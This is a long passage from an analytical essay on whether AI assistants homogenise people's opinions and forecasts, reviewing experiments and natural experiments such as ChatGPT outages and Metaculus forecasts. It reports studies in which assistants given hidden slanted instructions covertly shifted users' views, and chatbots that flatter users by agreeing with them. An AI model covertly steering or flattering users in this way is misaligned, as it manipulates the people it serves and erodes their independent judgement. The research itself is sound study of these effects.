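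Suppose the bank's vendor releases a new model that uses the marker word less, so q drops from 11% to 3%, while the share of AI-edited memos climbs from 20% to 50%. The word now appears in 2% of memos. If the bank still assumes q is 11%, it will estimate that AI edits 10% of its memos and report that use has halved when it has more than doubled.

The value of p can rise too, because people pick up words they read and hear. Kosch and colleagues mention evidence that typical chatbot words have spread into spontaneous speech on academic podcasts. A word can also become more common for reasons unrelated to AI. "Tapestry", a supposed AI marker, peaked at CHI in 1995, when researchers were discussing a filtering system of that name.

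Even a perfect estimate of a would measure only exposure. The bank could use it to choose where to look for drift, for instance in the departments whose memos changed most, but not to determine whether anyone's views had changed.

### From text to belief

Suppose ten of the bank's officers favour lending more to small firms and ten oppose it, and all twenty have the chatbot polish their memos. The memos come back with the same headings, the same caveats and a balanced tone, so they are more alike in wording and probably in the points they raise. If the chatbot also softens conclusions, as it may have done in the essays on money and happiness, even a reader who looks only at positions will find agreement, although the officers would still split ten to ten in a secret ballot.

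Now suppose the chatbot has persuaded the ten opponents over several months, as they asked it questions in private, and everyone writes her memo unaided. One officer argues from her branch's figures, another from a conversation with a client, and a third from the last recession. The wording and ideas are as varied as before, so the change shows only in the positions the officers take. If some of them don't write memos at all, the archive won't include their views.

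The InstructGPT essays and the heavy users' essays on money and happiness provide fairly good evidence for the first kind of error. Evidence for the second kind is weaker. The college applications show that ideas can narrow while wording stays varied, but an idea in an application essay isn't necessarily a belief. Experiments that also measured writers' own attitudes directly test the link between written ideas and beliefs.

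When a bank's staff all use the same editing tool, a rise in similarity between their memos is therefore very weak evidence that their views have converged. If, for example, memos become more alike in 90% of firms where views have converged and in 80% of firms where only the editing has changed, a bank that considered the two equally likely should raise its estimate that views have converged from 50% to only 53%. For a similar reason, stable or rising variety is weak evidence that views have not converged.

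Earlier drafts are much better evidence than finished documents. Abdulhai and colleagues could separate the models' changes from the students' only because the 2021 collection had kept the first drafts. Many word processors keep them too. If an officer drafts a memo before consulting the chatbot at all, her draft is close to a private first judgement. The difference between the draft and the final memo then comes from the editing, and a change in her drafts from year to year at least reflects a change in what she chose to write.

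## Experiments on opinions, forecasts and teams

Memos can converge while the people who wrote them still disagree, so a more direct way to look for drift is to ask people what they think, let some of them use an assistant, and ask again. Researchers have done this with opinions about social media and the death penalty and with forecasts of share prices. They have also studied what people say to each other after using an assistant. In several of these experiments, people's answers moved toward the assistant's. The effect on a group is less clear, because a group's judgements can change in three ways and most of the experiments measured only one.

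### Shifts, spread and shared mistakes

A group's average judgement and its dispersion can change independently. Either change can show up on a single question, but measuring error correlation, r, takes more than one. Suppose a chatbot raises three credit officers' estimates by three points for farm loans, lowers them by three for shop loans, and continues this way across other loan types, raising estimates as often as it lowers them. Over many questions the mean shift is zero, and on each question the officers' estimates are as far apart as before. But their errors now tend to be in the same direction, so averaging their estimates helps less. Dispersion can also fall without any rise in r. If each officer studies a different batch of loan files, all three estimates move closer to the truth, and therefore to each other, while their errors stay independent.

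*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) likewise defines diversity in crowds of language models as weakly correlated errors, not as spread among the estimates. The usual correlation coefficient, r, misses one kind of shared error because it subtracts each person's average error first. If a chatbot adds two points to every estimate on every question, r stays the same and only the average error shows the chatbot's influence.

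### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. They could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without help.

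In a survey afterwards, 35% of people who had written alone said that social media was good for society, and 33% said it wasn't. Among those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said it was good. The favourable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes. Only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

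Jakesch and colleagues tested for a shift in mean opinion, but their figures also allow a rough estimate of the spread. If answers are scored as −1, 0 and 1, the variance is about 0.68 among people who wrote alone and 0.66 among those who used the favourable assistant, so an organization that tracked only the spread would have missed the shift almost completely.

The same experiment shows how assistants can widen the range of views. If half a firm used the favourable assistant and half the critical one, the two halves would end up about 0.41 standard deviations apart, raising the firm's overall variance by about 4%.

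Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone.

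Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect. That comparison helps to separate learning from drift. If the arguments alone had persuaded people, the list should have worked about as well, so part of the shift seems to come from writing alongside the assistant. (People may also have skimmed the list.)

Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggested words, even though they probably disagreed with the assistant more than average to begin with. An employer that measured influence by counting accepted suggestions would have recorded no influence on these users.

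The second experiment used suggestions from GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier, so they could see how each person's views changed. The opinions of people who wrote alone didn't shift, while those of people with the slanted assistant shifted toward its position. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". Most participants called the suggestions reasonable and denied that the assistant had influenced them. A bank therefore probably can't detect drift by asking its officers whether the chatbot has changed their minds,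 and training them about AI bias may not prevent it.

### Chatbots without a planted opinion

Researchers had told those assistants to argue for one side. Commercial chatbots often agree with whatever the user already thinks, a tendency known as sycophancy. This would probably make colleagues disagree more, since each of them hears that she is right.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 US adults. Each person made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or what a company would earn. For each decision, participants first stated which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases, they then made their final choice immediately. In the rest, they chatted for about three minutes before choosing with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, which had instructions either to imitate a consumer chatbot or to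 be more sycophantic than one.

The ordinary version sided with its users, giving 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the opposite. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but didn't leave people further apart than no chat did.

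Some of this convergence came from learning, because accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between those tasks and subjective ones, such as deciding how much money to give away. On the subjective tasks, the narrower gap could mean that the chatbot raised points people had overlooked, or that it drew them toward the choice it presented as sensible. People who used AI tools at least once a week converged more, so the effect may be stronger in offices where AI is routine.

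A gap between two camps is only part of dispersion, because people within each camp also differ. If the camps are equal in size, start one standard deviation apart, and keep the same internal spread, narrowing the gap by 0.22 standard deviations lowers the total variance by about 10%.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people gave an opinion on a policy, reflected on it, and then discussed it in a group. When an AI system guided the reflection, 30.1% of people changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% with a static version of the exercise and 17.4% in the control group. The average opinion moved about equally in all three conditions over the whole experiment. But during the discussion, the distance between the most extreme members of each group shrank most among people who had prepared with the AI.

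This is the opposite of the result for the social media posts. An organization that tracked only the mean would have noticed nothing unusual about the AI-guided groups. But the distance between extremes depends on only two people, so one stubborn member can hide convergence among everyone else.

Counting how many people change their minds does not measure any of the three changes. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. The 83 participants started out almost evenly split, with 42 in favour and 37 against. If equal numbers switched in each direction, the group's mean and dispersion would be unchanged.

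### Forecasts of share prices and other numbers

Forecasts have an advantage over opinions because they eventually turn out right or wrong. For *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the participants saw a recent price chart and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT alone or to discuss the price in small groups without it.

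The managers who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also gave more forecasts with decimals. The researchers took this as a sign of overconfidence, but some managers may have copied the decimals from ChatGPT's figure.

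The available accounts of the experiment give the average changes but not the spread of forecasts before and after. The average rise of $5.11 could mean that everyone added about five dollars, which would leave the spread unchanged, or that the pessimists moved up to ChatGPT's figure while the optimists stayed where they were, which would reduce the spread.

Every manager forecast the same price, so the experiment can't measure error correlation, and its finding on accuracy rests on a single outcome. If Nvidia's shares had climbed enough that month, the same optimism would have looked like good judgement. But there is some reason to expect ChatGPT to bias many people's forecasts in the same direction. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend recent price trends too far and are too optimistic about returns.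 Nvidia's share price had risen steeply, so managers who asked ChatGPT about it separately could all have got the same error from it.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) used six questions and found the opposite effect on accuracy. In November 2023, its 991 participants forecast end-of-year figures, such as the number of commercial flights in operation or the rouble's exchange rate. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, told to reason like a skilled forecaster. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events usually happen. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

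People who used the careful assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the overconfident one had an average error 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants wasn't significant, and one question with extreme answers had a large influence on it. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its answer was 471% too high. People who used it still did about as well on that question as the control group, so they evidently didn't copy everything they read.

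Convergence can be harmless, as it was on the question about flights. The average error was 0.39 in the control group and 0.03 with the overconfident assistant, and the standard deviation of the errors fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Forecasts that are all close to the truth are also close to each other, so dispersion had to fall. Most people have little idea how many flights there are, and the assistant could supply a reasonable starting figure.

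Schoenegger and colleagues also predicted that assisted forecasters would become too alike, worsening the group's combined forecast, but their data did not consistently support this. The forecasters' errors could still have become more correlated, since a very accurate chatbot improved the twenty credit officers' average even though r rose to 0.44. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't isolate why accuracy improved.

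Error correlation is easier to measure in the assistants than in their users. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that level, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 models with independent errors.

An organization can use an assistant's accuracy without exposing every member's judgement to its errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes work by Abels and Lenaerts on hybrid crowds, which combine answers from people and language models. With 2 to 16 respondents, hybrid crowds did better than groups of only people or only models, because the people's answers were more varied and the models' answers were more accurate. The bank could combine its credit officers'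 estimates with the chatbot's in the same way. If the officers estimate alone and the bank then adds the chatbot's answer with a weight of 0.17, the combined error variance is 0.042. This equals the lowest error variance the officers could achieve by consulting the chatbot themselves, but leaves their own judgements unchanged.

### From the user to her colleagues

People who use an assistant later talk to people who don't. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (first titled *AI's Social Forcefield*), Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) looked for traces of the assistant in these conversations.

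In the first of two experiments, 97 people, mostly students, answered five customer complaints with the help of GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant either warm and empathetic or formal. Each person then spent about five minutes discussing the work face to face with an experimenter who didn't know which version that person had used.

People who work on the same complaints will share some vocabulary regardless of which assistant they use. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared each person's speech with the words her own assistant had used and with those the other style of assistant had used with someone else. "Sorry", for example, reached 35 users of the empathetic assistant and 3 users of the formal one. An average utterance shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own assistant and 2.79 with the other. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra word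 in every five utterances.

The difference is also in wording, not opinion. Before and after using the assistant, participants wrote down what strategy a customer service team should adopt, and their answers did not differ significantly between the two styles of assistant. The answers were short, so this was a weak test.

In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams had 40 minutes on a video call to work out the rules of a treasure puzzle. A recorded voice, which the researchers introduced as an AI assistant, occasionally gave a hint. Some teams got useful hints and others got useless or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. The puzzle's symbols had no standard names, so the researchers could check whether a team adopted the assistant's names or made up its own.

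After the assistant gave a hint, teams' use of its term for a central part of the puzzle rose by 6 percentage points relative to terms the hint hadn't mentioned. The increase was 15 points when the assistant had a human voice and gave useful hints, and about zero when it had a robotic voice and gave useless ones. For minor things, such as the gems in the treasure chests, teams picked up the assistant's words even when its hints were useless. They did this even though participants generally distrusted the assistant and 77% didn't consider it a member of the team. These figures are for whole teams, so we can't tell from them whether the most distrustful participants adopted the terms as readily as everyone else.

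Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. This might matter more to a bank than vocabulary does. If an assistant brings up unemployment in every answer about loan defaults, the credit committee may spend its meetings on unemployment and never discuss interest rates. In a survey, how far team members agreed about strategy depended on the type of assistant, but each type had only five teams.

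Neither experiment tested whether the influence spread to people who had no contact with the assistant. In the customer service experiment, the listener was an experimenter whose views nobody measured, and in the puzzle experiment, everyone heard the hints. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that drift can reach non-users through everyday conversation and advice, for instance by lowering a group's standards for checking claims. They propose a research framework and do not test this claim.

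If they are right, conversation, like shared memos, can make a comparison of users with non-users understate the assistant's effect. For example, if half of a bank's officers use a chatbot that raises their estimates by 0.4 points, and the other half pick up some of that increase from their colleagues, the difference between the two groups will be less than 0.4 points.

| Share of the shift that non-users pick up | Difference between users and non-users | Shift in the bank's average |
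|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| All | 0 | 0.4 |

The more the influence spreads, the further the bank's average moves and the less the comparison reveals. (Study designs that allow for spillover belong with the auditing of the organization.)

### How far the results carry to an organization

The evidence is strongest for shifts in the mean and weakest for the errors that colleagues share.

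| Experiment | What it measured | Which change this bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Average answer to a survey question | Mean shift |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Average attitude on a five-point scale | Mean shift |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap between people who leaned opposite ways; accuracy | Dispersion, in part |
| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | Average opinion; distance between each group's extremes | Mean shift and dispersion |
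| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Average forecast; accuracy on one outcome | Mean shift |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Accuracy of individuals and of the group | The harm that error correlation could do, but not r itself |
| Riedl and colleagues | Words, topics of conversation, agreement on strategy | None of the three directly |

The slanted assistants probably overstate how much an ordinary chatbot changes opinions on a given topic. In the experiment on social media, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested argued for the planted view, and few employers would knowingly buy such a product. The results for sycophantic chatbots are a better guide to everyday use, and they cover a more recent model, GPT-5.2, as well as an older one. Today's assistants are more capable than any of these, which could make them more persuasive but could also mean that people are more often right to follow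 them.

Most of the participants did not know each other, and many earned a few dollars for an opinion that nobody would hold them to. A credit officer who must defend her estimate to a committee has more reason to resist a chatbot's answer, but also more reason to ask for one, since she faces hard questions under time pressure and her colleagues ask the same chatbot.

The main gap is in evidence about long-term effects. Dolan reports that the experiments with slanted suggestions measured only short-term effects, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call for research over much longer periods. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with many repetitions, though on a much simpler task. In each of 300 rounds, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then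 change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched, and their judgements became more biased.

Extrapolating from an afternoon's experiment to a year of use requires knowing how quickly a shift in opinion fades. If a weekly session with an assistant moves someone by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next session, the total levels off at 0.4. If only a tenth fades, it levels off at 2.0, an enormous change of opinion. Both figures assume that every session has the same effect, which is unlikely once someone is close to the assistant's position. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed their participants weeks before the writing task. Another survey a few weeks after such a task, with no assistant available, would show how much of the shift remains.

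## Natural experiments: outages, new model versions and product launches

Researchers can't learn from a short laboratory study how a year of using an assistant affects people's judgement, and few employers would take the assistant away from half their staff for an experiment. Some researchers therefore use natural experiments, which are outside events that change people's access to an assistant for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. For example, if ChatGPT goes down at noon because a database fails, the people who trade shares that afternoon probably hold much the same opinions as those who traded the day before.

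Four studies use natural experiments of this kind: ChatGPT outages, ChatGPT's launch, new model versions, and the addition of AI to a financial database. All four cover markets or large groups of users rather than a single organization, and their results differ on whether AI makes people's judgements more alike.

### Share trading while ChatGPT was down

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT was down from 12:41 New York time until after the stock market closed. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, uses this outage and twenty others from 2023 and 2024 to study retail investors, who trade with their own money. The outages overlapped with between 16 minutes and six and a half hours of trading. For each stock, the study compares every five-minute interval during an outage with the same clock time on the previous five trading days. It includes 2,340 stocks and about 1.56 million intervals.

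During ChatGPT outages, retail trading volume was 5.6% lower and the number of retail trades was 6.3% lower than at the same times on earlier days. Measures of disagreement among investors rose, and share prices moved together less. He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer".

Nobody asked these investors what they believed, though. The study infers disagreement from trading volume, on the theory that people trade because they disagree about what a share is worth. But retail trading fell during the outages, so why did disagreement appear to rise? The answer lies in how the study defines its main measure:

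disagreement = retail turnover in one stock − turnover in the whole market

Turnover is the fraction of existing shares that change hands. The measure subtracts the market's turnover, and the resulting difference averages −1.16 in this sample. If all trading falls by the same percentage, the difference moves closer to zero, which counts as a rise in disagreement. A general fall of 6% would raise the measure by about 0.07, and the reported rise was 0.107. Roughly two thirds of the rise could therefore come from a general fall in trading, without any change in opinion. Another measure, which doesn't subtract the market's turnover, also rose, but it too relies on trading volume.

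The balance between buying and selling is a more direct test of whether ChatGPT pushed investors to the same side. If it did, their orders should be more one-sided when ChatGPT is working than during outages. The difference was not significant, and the estimate pointed the other way. The balance fluctuated about 1% more during outages, but a balance calculated from fewer trades is noisier anyway.

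#### Did prices really move together less?

He measured common movement with principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern that explains the most variation in many prices at once. Within an industry, this pattern explained 20.8% of the variation in five-minute returns on control days and 14.1% during outages.

Some of this gap probably comes from the method. The control sample pools up to five days, so it is about five times as long as the outage. The study subtracts the share that random numbers would produce, but this correction removes too much from short samples. By a rough calculation, with thirty stocks and a true common share of 20%, the method would show a gap of three or four percentage points even if prices moved together just as much during the outage. Another test in the study, which uses windows of equal length, also found less common movement during outages, but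 only at the 10% significance level.

The control days are also a problem. For the outage on 20 March 2023, they fall in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were unusually turbulent. Almost any calmer day would have shown less common movement than that week, whether or not ChatGPT was working. He also reports that market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages. Losing one chatbot for an hour or two is unlikely to have calmed the whole American stock market that much, so the outages may have fallen on quieter days.

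He repeated the analysis without company news days and without scheduled economic announcements, and most results held. In a placebo test that treated the day before each outage as the outage, the fall in retail volume was not statistically significant, but it was 43% as large as the fall measured for the real outages.

Even a perfect outage study could miss drift, because an investor who consulted ChatGPT in the morning still remembers its answer at noon.

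#### Overreaction or better information

If ChatGPT does make investors trade alike, the reason may be that they have all learned the same true thing. To test this, he looked at how prices moved after heavy retail selling. Prices should stay down if the sellers knew something and recover if they overreacted. With ChatGPT available, prices fell a little further in the minutes after the selling, then recovered within three to five days. This reversal disappeared during outages, although most of the differences were significant only at the 10% level. He takes this as a sign that ChatGPT's users overreact together.

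The results for buying point in the opposite direction. Taken at face value, they mean that retail investors picked worse shares without ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to keep rising in the days after heavy retail buying. During outages, they tended to fall over the next three days. He writes that buying shows no significant outage effect, but this three-day difference is significant at the 1% level. None of the selling differences in the same regressions is significant at the 5% level.

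That would fit the other major outage study, Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025), which also found that trading fell when ChatGPT was down, especially in firms with fresh news. Trading fell by about 6% across eight outages between February and August 2023, according to Alvin Lee's interview with Cheng, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. In both studies, individual trades moved prices less during outages and prices varied less. The study discussed above attributes this to less shared overreaction, while Cheng and colleagues attribute it to less trading by informed investors. The results fit both explanations.

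To study the long run, Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the fall in a firm's trading volume during outages to estimate how much its investors rely on AI, as they explain in the working-paper version of *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2024). More AI-assisted trading went with share prices that carried more information about the firm. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ecker, Li and colleagues used records of what investors asked an AI platform. They also found that AI use goes with more informed trading, though they agree with He that it goes with lower liquidity, meaning that shares become harder to trade without moving the price.

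The findings may differ because they reflect different investors. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume fell most in firms owned by institutions that trade often, while He studied only retail investors. Research by Peng and co-authors on AI-written posts gives this explanation some support. Such posts helped prices reflect information on Seeking Alpha, a site with editors, but encouraged speculation on the unmoderated forum WallStreetBets.

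The number of users may matter too. Cheng told Lee that the benefit depends on "a relatively small number of people using ChatGPT to trade". If everyone relied on one tool, he said, there would "only be one voice in the market". The twenty credit officers also gained as a group only while few of them relied heavily on the chatbot.

Language models are a plausible source of shared overreaction because they predict that recent price trends will continue, a tendency that Chen and colleagues found hard to remove. But the models' forecasts were also too optimistic, which would explain excessive buying better than the excessive selling that He reports.

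#### Why AI agents that resist the crowd don't settle the question

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models relied more on their own information than finance professionals did, which seems to contradict He. They gave four models the task from an earlier laboratory experiment, in which 32 professionals traded an asset whose value they didn't know. Each trader received a private hint about the value and could see what others had done. The models followed their private hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models fell into cascades, where traders ignore their own hints because of what others have done, in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

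Here, herding means ignoring your own information to follow other people. Hansen and Lee explicitly set aside the danger that many investors rely on similar models. That danger can easily arise without herding. If a hundred officers each trust the same chatbot over their colleagues, they all end up with the chatbot's error even though they aren't following the crowd.

One variation of the experiment shows how such an error could arise. The private hints were coloured, and the models made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad. People who relied on the models for this task would have made similar mistakes, even without seeing each other's decisions.

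The outages are therefore fairly good evidence that some investors use ChatGPT while they trade, but weak evidence that it makes their beliefs more alike. He also mentions a study by Even-Tov and colleagues of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which found that the ban raised the correlation across investors' holdings. If ChatGPT had been making investors more alike, the ban might have been expected to lower that correlation. But the rise could mean that each investor's portfolio became less diversified, rather than that investors became more similar to each other.

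### Crowd forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch

Forecasts reflect beliefs more directly than trades do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro used questions from Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, to examine whether the site's forecasts moved toward language models' answers after ChatGPT became available. He also measured how similar the models' errors are.

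#### How alike the models' errors are

The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes had an average correlation of 0.77. The three pairs were similar, with GPT-4o and Claude at 0.82 and the other two at about 0.75. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were both nearly certain and right. Without them, the average correlation was almost the same, at 0.78.

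These figures need more caution than the comparison with people's typical 0.1 to 0.3 suggests. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Forecasters answering the same question share its outcome, and this alone makes their errors correlated. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two people who know nothing pick unrelated probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both forecasts are usually too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no, so the errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though the forecasts are unrelated.

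A correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself show that the models share a way of thinking. The average of the three models is still hardly better than one of them, but that is partly because nobody could have foreseen the outcomes. The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from earlier research. Isolating what the models share would require comparing them with individual people on the same questions.

All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with mean squared errors of 0.161 to 0.183 compared with the crowd's 0.084. If the crowd's forecasts had drifted toward the models', they would probably have become less accurate.

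#### Whether the crowd moved

To look for such drift, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each, he compared the last crowd forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007).

It would be easy to stop there and report that AI had influenced the crowd. But the models' answers tend to be closer to the truth than a coin toss, and a crowd that follows the news also moves toward the truth. Spiro therefore fitted a version of the pull regression that uses the eventual outcome as a stand-in for the evidence:

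change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' answer − earlier forecast)

The coefficient of 0.023 means that, apart from its movement toward the truth, the crowd covered about 2% of the distance to the models' answers. This is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

The result shows how a pattern that looks like AI influence can come from ordinary learning. It does not rule out AI influence, because a test with this sample would miss an effect of 0.023 about three times out of four. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would be enough to reliably detect an effect of that size, but its standard error implies that about 1,300 are needed.

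The confidence interval runs up to 0.073, so the study could not rule out that the crowd moved 7% of the remaining distance to the models' answers every three months. At that rate, it would cover half the distance in a little over two years, which would be a serious drift for an organization.

An effect is also harder to find because the second forecast came only two or three months after the launch, when people were just beginning to use ChatGPT. The model they had was much weaker than the ones whose answers Spiro collected in 2025, and it may have given different answers. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters who care about their record, and its crowd forecast is a kind of median, so a few people copying a chatbot can barely move it. Employees who ask a chatbot every day and never see their predictions scored could easily behave differently.

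Spiro also found no change in the variance of the forecasts. But this is the variance of the crowd's answers across different questions, not of different people's opinions on one question, so it doesn't measure the kind of dispersion that matters for an organization.

#### A resemblance that came first

If people absorb a model's biases, they should begin to make mistakes on the same subjects. Spiro sorted questions into five categories and compared the models' average error in each with the crowd's. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the correlation between the two was 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points. On questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28.

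These correlations are fragile because they rest on only five categories, and the later sample has just 8 technology questions and 6 on health. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance could produce, found no significant change (p = 0.92), so the drop is poor evidence that people learned to resist AI. The earlier resemblance is more useful, even though it just misses the usual 5% threshold. The models presumably learned from what people had written, so they could have picked up mistakes people were already making. A test for shared errors therefore needs records from before the chatbot arrived.

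A colleague with a different background might challenge an officer who expects too much of a new technology, but a chatbot that learned from the same optimistic articles she read would probably confirm her view. Spiro argues that AI may entrench existing errors more than it introduces new ones. A study that looks only for movement toward the chatbot would miss that effect, because the officer's estimate wouldn't move.

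### New versions and what users talk about

ChatGPT launched only once, but vendors replace their models every few months. Qiu and colleagues used these replacements to test their idea that models learn beliefs from users and feed them back. They worked with WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and OpenAI's models, recorded over a year in 2023 and 2024.

They first had a language model extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad clusters nearer the trunk. Most of their tests use only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they pick two concepts at random from what users wrote, find the smallest cluster that contains both, and calculate

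diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of whole tree / size of smallest shared cluster]) / log(size of whole tree)

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If most pairs share only the trunk, the ratio is 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair falls into a cluster of a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If 99.9% of pairs are unrelated and the other 0.1% are two mentions of the same concept, the average ratio is about 1,000, so diversity again falls to 0.5. One concept that makes up about 3% of all mentions would be enough to cause this. A fall in the measure could therefore mean that users' interests narrowed, or just that many of them asked about the same election.

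#### Kinks at version changes

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to look for a kink, or sudden change in trend, on the dates when the site switched to a new version. The method assumes that everything else that affects diversity, such as the mix of users, changes smoothly, so a kink on one of those dates must come from the new version.

Qiu and colleagues found a downward bend in diversity at all three version changes they had data on, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Most of their other diversity measures gave similar results. The long-run trends were less consistent. Over the year, diversity in moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They suggest that people may have moved some tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference.

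Overall diversity could also fall because of a change in who uses the site, even if no individual changes. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for identity, language, time and other factors. All six variants of this test linked new model versions to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07. So the effect on individuals is weaker and less certain than the bends in the overall trend.

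A new version may also change what people type for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop, for example if it refuses more political questions or gives shorter answers that prompt different follow-ups. Two of the three versions have the date 25 January in their names, so if the site adopted them at about the same time, one news event could have produced both bends. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

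The measure's largest limitation is that it tracks topics rather than beliefs. If one user argues for the death penalty and another against it, the measure records the same concept twice and counts the pair as less diverse. If a bank's officers all start asking about interest rates because the central bank has just raised them, their conversations become more alike, even though their forecasts of loan defaults may be moving apart. Chat logs are still useful because they show who asked what and when, but someone has to collect the officers' judgements separately.

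### More sources and less accurate forecasts

The last study concerns financial analysts at brokerages, whose work resembles that of the credit officers. They write reports on companies and forecast those companies' earnings. On 14 December 2023, the data provider FactSet introduced Mercury, an assistant that answers questions from its databases, and gave existing subscribers access at no extra cost. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) compared analysts' reports from before and after the launch. Their September 2026 version, whose figures differ from those in earlier drafts, covers 46,853 report-firm pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

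The study compares how reports that cite FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. This design, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally. The study also controls for lasting differences between analysts and for year-to-year changes at each firm and brokerage.

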